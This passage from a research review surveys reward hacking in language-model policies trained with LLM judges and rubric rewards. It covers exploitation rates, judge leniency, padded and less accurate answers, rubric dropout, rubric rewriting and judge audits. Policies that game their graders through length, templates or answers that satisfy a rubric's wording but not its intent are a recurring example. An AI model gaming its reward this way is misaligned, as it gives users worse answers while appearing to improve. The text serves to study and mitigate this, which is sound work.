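Using a reference judge from another developer reduces the risk of inherited faults, but judges from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K using their own judgments as the reward, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% were correct. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 14 billion parameters, also accepted wrong answers from these policies, and a strict ensemble of the three families accepted 55% of them. Training against the ensemble did not solve the problem.

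One cause is that models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with known answers to multiple-choice questions. When a judge and the model it was grading agreed on a wrong option, the judge marked it as right, so judges consistently overestimated models less accurate than themselves. They also underestimated more accurate models, so a policy that becomes better than its reference judge may lose marks for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

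A rise in the reference's score is weaker evidence than a fall. When the training judge's score rises and the reference's falls, the two must disagree about the new answers, and if the reference is much more capable than the policy, the policy is most likely exploiting the training judge. When both scores rise, the policy may have improved or may have found a fault that both judges share. This ambiguity affects every study that uses a model as its reference, including Gao and colleagues' original experiment, which defined quality as whatever the larger reward model preferred. The concern is greater when the reference supplied the training judge's data or belongs to the same family. Zhang and colleagues grade their policies with gpt-oss-120b, and one of their training judges is gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same series. A panel of models from different developers, as in *Reward Hacking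 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a better safeguard, but it can still miss errors that all its members make.

People easily spotted the text that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so reading a sample of answers from late in training is an easy check that scores can't replace. It works less well for errors like the wrong sum in Wang's experiment, which a reader could easily miss. To catch those, researchers need to test the judge on the policy's current answers to questions with known solutions. Kenton and colleagues did this throughout training and found that the correlation between their judge's verdicts and the correct answers fell steadily, even though the judge didn't change.

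## Experiments on long training with rubric rewards

A rubric splits the grade into yes-or-no verdicts, so researchers can find the exact criteria that the training judge marks as met and a reference judge does not. A single score from 0 to 9 can show that the two judges disagree, but not what they disagree about. Researchers can also check whether a policy that actually meets the criteria gives better answers, because a rubric may leave out things that matter.

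In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and much more expensive one, gpt-oss-120b. The reference was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

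On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of the weak judge's errors were marking criteria as met when the panel had found them unmet. In science, it made this error on 19.8% of criteria and the opposite error on 4.4%.

### New credit that the panel rejects

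Every 25 steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative, because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as exploited.

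| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate counts only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total reward is false. New credit also includes borderline cases and chance variation between answers, which may be why the weak judge's rates were already high at the first check. The rate can also rise because genuine improvement slows. If four of ten new credits are false, and the genuine ones later fall from six to two while the false ones stay at four, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. This probably explains some of the observed rise. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450,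 while the training judge's score kept rising.

The two policies differed in a similar way on HealthBench, which has its own physician-written rubrics, when GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

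Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both cases the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they gave better answers while receiving false credit at about the same pace. The researchers didn't test larger policies with the strong judge.

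The strong judge's rates are harder to interpret, because the panel may not be much more accurate than the strong judge. The researchers compared both judges and the panel members with about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts, using a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The strong judge scored 80.2, the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge may therefore have been right to give some of the credit that the panel rejected. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is more reliable, although each run was done only once.

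### Three ways the judge is too generous

Across the four runs, the training judge gave credit in 53,447 verdicts where the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into categories. The criteria and answers in this table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
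| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the usual dose and the maximum daily dose | Gives only the usual dose |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says not to drive after the procedure | Says the sedative causes drowsiness for several hours |
| Matches the topic, not the exact claim | 29.4% | Says the vaccine protects for about ten years | Says that protection fades over time |

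The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Those proportions also barely changed between subjects or as training went on. The policy seems to have found more and more opportunities to benefit from the same kinds of leniency, whereas the planted self-praise habit emerged late and then spread quickly.

Clearer instructions to the judge may not help much. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part was unmet, yet in 32.9% of the errors the judge accepted an answer that met only one of several requirements that all had to be met. The finding that the mix of error types was stable depends on the language models that described and sorted the errors. A model that tends to explain different mistakes in similar terms would make the mix look more stable than it is.

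*MetaRubric* (2026) found the same problem with another policy, Qwen3-8B, trained on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while the share of criteria that a stronger panel considered fully met declined overall. Throughout training, the judges often gave credit for information or actions that were entirely absent from the answer. The paper proposes estimating this "vacuous credit" and subtracting it from the reward.

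### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also raise its reward without any mistake by the judge. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure medicine, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning the kidneys and for suggesting a pharmacist. A three-page answer that does both earns full marks even if it makes two false statements about other drugs, because the rubric has no criterion for false statements.

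To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

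| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without the rubric told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This bias probably made the reversal larger. But all three judges gave the trained model lower marks for factual correctness, which is a reasonable concern in medical advice.

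In the other three runs, the trained model also lost to the untrained model when judges didn't see the rubric. A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The science run with the strong judge had the best result, but its trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

The most likely explanation is that the rubrics give little weight to avoiding mistakes. Among 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts, those that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the absence of errors or other faults had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the improvement adds about 13 points to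 the reward and the decline subtracts only 0.2, so the reward does little to discourage mistakes. The share of criteria met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a policy can attach one to almost any medical answer.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and answers contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the correlation between criteria met and the share of claims that were false was about zero. The number of errors therefore seems to have grown mostly because the policy made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable.

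This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not run the direct test of retraining a policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding faults. The rubrics can't be the only cause of the extra length, since answers trained with the same medical rubrics grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length, its overall rating without the rubric fell by just 0.24 points. This fits the idea that padding causes much of the drop in ratings, but the prompts differ in other ways too.

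Other studies suggest that the size of the reversal depends heavily on which model grades the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training improved coverage of the expected content but lowered scores on criteria from physicians. When Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, graded the answers, the policy gained 17.7 points on coverage and lost 8.2 on the physicians' criteria. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded them, the policy gained 5.5 and lost 28.1.

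Rubric training does not always make answers worse. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Two judges given a correct reference answer but no rubric rated its answers very slightly higher after training, for example 0.755 instead of 0.743 out of 1.

### How far quality falls, and what dropping criteria changes

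In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked policies over at least 600 training steps in most runs. Their study is not fully independent of the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, since it also comes largely from Scale AI and uses the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection. But it uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a different reference judge and trains different policies, which are Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy on prompts and rubrics outside its training data. The medical ones came from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science ones came from ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

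In medicine, the reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference judge's score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then, all of the policy's science answers reached the length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This rise and fall resembles the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

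Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a template that satisfies one of them earns reward again and again. Their remedy is to remove a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every step and compute the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j m_j\,w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j\,w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ stays and 0 if it is dropped. All answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, since otherwise an answer could win just by drawing easier ones. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. The table shows the reference's scores in percent; the last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

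| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout, which removes some of the rubric's criteria during training, reduces the decline in most settings, but much of it remains. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so stopping a run without dropout at its peak would give a better model than training with dropout to step 600.

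The smaller differences may be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. When they repeated a run with half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.2 in medicine in one run and 23.1 in another, and the lower score is no better than training without dropout. The gains of six or seven points in science are harder to explain by chance. The policies trained with dropout also remained ahead when the 8-billion-parameter runs were extended to two full passes through the data.

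It isn't obvious why dropout should work at all. On average, dropping half the criteria at random only halves every answer's lead, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely undoes that. What changes is the noise. If $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and each criterion is dropped independently, the variance that dropout adds to the answer's lead before that division is

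$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 0.3, one because of a single criterion and the other because of three criteria worth 0.1 each. With $f=0.5$, both leads average 0.15, but the standard deviation is 0.15 for the first and about 0.09 for the second. The policy should therefore learn more slowly from advantages that come from a single criterion.

If this argument is right, dropout should hardly slow a template that satisfies ten generic criteria at once, because its reward has little noise. That may be one reason why so much of the decline remains. The researchers treat the argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism. They also tried dropping criteria with similar wording together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same habit. In their chosen comparisons this added between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but the largest gain came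 from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the current answers did not help. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 27.0 late in training with this weighting, compared with 28.2 with the ordinary reward. Dropping 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

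Since dropout doesn't prevent the decline, it matters when training stops. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no reference judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the same policy finds those answers when it doesn't see the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\text{rubric})}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{length of }y}\right]$$

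As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. Within each of the four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ stalled or reversed in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising. For the three policy sizes, stopping at the highest $\Delta$ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward. The improvement was small because the panel's scores had mostly levelled off. $\Delta$ could be much more useful in runs like the science ones in *Rubric Dropout*, but that study did not test it.

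In the same measurements, the untrained policy scored 0.75 by the panel's verdicts when the medical rubric was in its prompt, while no later checkpoint from the weak-judge run scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already write answers that met most of the criteria before training, and training taught it only some of what to include when the rubric was not in the prompt.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

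*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. Unlike dropout, this can penalise faults that the original rubric doesn't mention. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria per prompt remain after duplicates are removed.

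They also derive a limit on how far missing criteria can distort training. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would push the policy's weights, $g_R$ the direction given by the incomplete rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

If the missing criteria have a total weight of 3 and a new criterion accounts for 2 of that, the bound shrinks to a third of its original size. This assumes that the judge marks every listed criterion correctly and that the new criterion belongs in the rubric. Either assumption can fail when a language model writes the criteria and grades against them.

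The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The last column gives the win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
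| New criteria from comparing with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| New criteria from comparing with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Training with fixed rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but didn't raise the length-controlled win rate. This suggests that most of the apparent gain came from longer answers, which is consistent with the medical results. New criteria improved both measures, but after controlling for length, their advantage over adding the same general criteria to every rubric was only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The method also improved results on the researchers' own expert questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for fixed rubrics.

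In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two answers from the policy gives the judge no example of a good one. They had GPT-4.1 write a high-quality answer to each prompt in advance. During training, a judge compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring attempt, the one most likely to be exploiting the rubric. If the attempt satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality and makes the rubric stricter on that point.

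In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric asked only whether the output was a script. The policy returned Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script and excluding a programming one. Breaking such a prohibition cancels the entire reward:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y)=r(y)\prod_{k\in P}s_k(y)$$

where $P$ is the set of prohibitions and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer obeys prohibition $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. With a plain weighted average, a policy could make up for a violation by doing well on other criteria. The veto removes that option, but it also makes a mistaken prohibition much more costly.

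Li and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's throughout training. With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. Only the model trained with the full CARE method was still improving at step 300, when it won 47% of comparisons.

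Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about hacking when the judge had a prepared answer to consult, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. The use of prepared answers also complicates the comparison with other methods, because CARE gives the policy indirect access to a much stronger model and then measures it against that model's answers. But copying those answers directly scored only 1.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.7 for CARE, so imitation alone doesn't explain CARE's advantage.

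The CARE paper also tested the method of Rezaei and colleagues, with mixed results. On Arena-Hard, the method beat fixed rubrics for both starting models, but on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, it did worse, at 80.4 compared with 83.3 for the instruction-tuned model. Rezaei and colleagues had found consistent gains with other prompts, judges and benchmarks. Adding criteria seems to help only if the criteria are good, and a weaker model may write worse ones.

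A 300-step run is also short for this purpose. Each prompt came up about once every 94 steps, and a revised rubric took effect only the next time its prompt appeared, so CARE could apply just a few revisions per prompt. The planted self-praise habits emerged after step 450. It is therefore unknown whether repeated rewriting would keep up with the policy in a much longer run, or whether errors in the rewritten rubrics would build up. *EvoRubrics* (2026) goes further and trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy, because as the policy improves, fixed criteria no longer distinguish between its answers.

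### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward needs to be most accurate among the highest-scoring answers, since training pushes the policy towards them. It refines rubrics in advance to separate excellent answers from good ones.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for bad answers that get full marks. One language model writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion in the rubric while failing the user. If the answer earns the full reward and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the valid criteria. This repeats for at most seven rounds.

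The method, RubricArmor, made rubrics more accurate at identifying the better of two answers. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt, 74.0% for those from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. It was important that the attacker write out a complete bad answer, as accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects.

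The researchers then trained three small policies with each kind of rubric, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, RubricArmor's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate was slightly below that of *Chasing the Tail* (39.6% against 40.0%), but its length-controlled win rate was higher (33.6% against 31.9%). This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the policy's wins depended less on length. *Rubric Armor* reports only final scores for these policies, so unlike *CARE*, it doesn't show whether quality peaks and then falls as training continues.

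*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write rubrics by attacking the rubrics they produce. Its 169 tasks demand a confident conclusion from documents that can't support one. For each task, a language model wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer intended to score well on it. The researchers counted the rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and went beyond a written list of what the documents allow.

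One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. The generated rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer that stated this number scored 100, while one that explained that the documents don't provide a probability scored 36.

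On 150 of the tasks, this happened with 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. The range rose to 36% to 98% on 45 especially hard tasks, but the researchers chose these because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on them, so the high figures don't represent ordinary prompts. Rubrics written from the list of permitted claims were never exploited on the same 45 tasks, which shows that good criteria were possible. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation for all three models tested but did not eliminate it. For the best of them, Claude Opus 5, it fell from 36% to 22%.

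These percentages depend strongly on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training usually cannot do. A policy has to find loopholes by trial and error, so the test shows which rubrics can be exploited but not whether or how soon a training run would exploit them.

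## Audits of judges and comparisons of the policies they train

A developer could choose among candidate judges by measuring each one's consistency, bias and agreement on a fixed set of answers, which takes much less compute than training a policy with each judge. This works only if the measurements predict how good the trained policy will be. Two recent studies tested whether they do by training policies with judges that had already been measured.

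### Repeatable judges and biased judges

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges at temperature 0, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had near-perfect consistency but the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had both high consistency (0.988) and high position bias (0.125). Consistency doesn't cause the bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as consistent (0.977) but had a position bias of only 0.038, so an auditor has to measure both.

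Position bias matters only for rewards based on comparisons, since a judge that scores one answer at a time has no second answer to favour. For other judge rewards, the more worrying result is that a judge's performance can depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. A judge's results on one set of answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it judges the answers a policy writes late in training. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

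Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested twelve biases by planting them. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. For biases of style, a language model rewrote the worse answer to include a feature such as an invented citation, a confident tone or attractive formatting, and removed the same feature from the better answer. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The researchers then measured how often a judge that had been right about the original pair was wrong about the altered one:

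$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before}}$$

The table shows six of their 18 judges. The last two are reward models.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 |
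| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | 14.2 |

The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. The planted features lowered one model's accuracy by 1.5 points and the other's by 14.2.

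The sensitivity figure exaggerates the bias of the better judges, since some verdicts change simply because the text changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, so the planted features changed its overall accuracy very little. GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes were almost all from right to wrong. Sensitivity also varies widely between biases, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's o4-mini changed a correct verdict in 5.6% of cases when the worse answer cited an authority, but in 30.5% when the worse answer was longer. Length is also one of the easiest features for a policy to produce.

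### Larger judges, and judges trained to resist bias

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 judges with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, both before and after biases were planted. Sensitivity fell noticeably with size among judges that write out a verdict, while reward models had low sensitivity at every size. However, all these judges had been trained on examples with planted biases, so the trend may not hold for judges without such training. Accuracy also does not always rise smoothly with size. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges to give compatible verdicts when scoring and when comparing. On one test, these judges agreed with human labels 71.5% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 69.3% at 4 billion and 76.8% at 8 billion.

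By Zhou and colleagues' own measure, training against bias worked well, cutting the sensitivity of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 26.9% to 10.8%. But this judge then did better on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). A likely reason is that the answer with the planted feature was the worse one in most training examples, so the judge may have learned to penalize the feature. This would be a new bias in the opposite direction, and a policy trained with such a judge might learn to leave out citations that readers need. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by training a policy.

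### Twelve judges and the policies they trained

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as rubric judges on medical prompts from HealthBench. Agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 on individual criteria ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%. They chose 12 of the models, from very cheap to expensive, as judges for training Qwen3 policies with GRPO. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a set of professional tasks with expert rubrics.

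Three reference judges from different developers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the finished policies, and the researchers averaged their scores. All three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in a sample. The table shows the results on a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench prompts after about 100 steps. F1 measures how well the judge agrees with the reference. It combines precision, the share of criteria the judge marks as met that the reference also marks as met, and recall, the share of criteria the reference marks as met that the judge also marks as met. A dash means no run was completed.

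| Training judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
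| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Agreement does identify the worst judge, LFM2 24B. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it accepted 76% of the criteria that were met according to the references and roughly 68% of those that were not. Its $J$ was therefore only about 0.08, close to the value at which a reward carries no information. When the smallest policy was trained with this judge, its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

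Among the other judges, agreement is a poor guide to how well the trained policy scores. Grok 4.20, with an F1 of 0.71, trained the best 8B policy, while gpt-oss-20b, with an F1 of 0.81, trained one of the weaker ones. Without LFM2 24B and Qwen3 8B, the correlation between a judge's F1 and its 8B policy's score is only about 0.28, and ten judges are too few to distinguish this from no correlation or a fairly strong one. Part of the problem is that both measures are noisy. The agreement figures come from 40 tasks with 454 criteria, so an accuracy near 80% is uncertain by about four points either way. The policy scores come from 140 other tasks, and the study did not run controlled repeats to measure how much they vary by chance.

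Plesner and colleagues also checked which measurements of the judges accounted for differences between policies across all domains and sizes. With the Qwen3 8B judge excluded, the choice of judge explained an additional 25.5% of the variation in policy scores. Accuracy on single criteria captured about two thirds of that, and F1 just under half. Consistency across repeated gradings explained 0.2%, the least of any measure tested. Grok 4.20, for example, had one of the lowest consistencies in the screening (66.7%) but still trained the best 8B policy. These results fit the theoretical argument that consistency speeds up the learning of good and bad features alike, but they don't confirm it, because the runs were short and the analysis describes existing results instead of predicting new ones.

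### What "cheap" costs

The cheap judges did well on average. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 to grade 1,000 HealthBench tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the three domains, 8B policies trained with Gemma scored 1.0 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best judge in each setting, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. The average gap was 2.7 points when the judge was the cheapest one with an accuracy of at least 80%, which on HealthBench was usually gpt-oss-20b at $0.08.

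These averages somewhat overstate how well the cheap judges do. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies did, so its gap would probably be larger in a new comparison. The "best" judge was only the best of those they trained with, and they did not train with any of the three reference judges. On the mixed HealthBench prompts, the cheapest-judge rule fell 6.2 points short and achieved 46% of the possible improvement.

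The averages also cover only the 8B policy. With the two smaller policies, 11 of 19 runs scored below the untrained model on the mixed prompts, including both runs with gpt-oss-20b. Only Gemini 3 Flash and the two Gemma judges improved both policies. If this is right, a mediocre judge is more likely to make a smaller policy worse. However, the baselines look a little suspicious, because the untrained 4B model scored higher than the untrained 8B model. On hard prompts alone, most of the same runs did beat the untrained policy.

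In law and finance, most judges produced nearly identical results. Six of the eight financial runs ended at 0.45 or 0.46, up from 0.23 before training. One of the two exceptions was the run with gpt-oss-120b as judge, which reached only 0.38 even though that judge had the third-highest F1. By the end of that run, 96% of the policy's answers hit the length limit, compared with 9% at the start, so many may have lost marks because they were cut off. Answers grew towards the limit with every judge in these two domains. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate whether the added text was useful detail or padding.

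### When a policy judges itself

The most surprising result in the table is from Qwen3 8B. As a judge, it had an F1 of 0.76 on hard prompts, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but the score of the 8B policy it trained fell from 0.16 to 0.08, while that of Gemma's policy rose to 0.34. This may be because Qwen3 8B's policy began as the same model as its judge, so the judge rewarded mistakes that it would also make.

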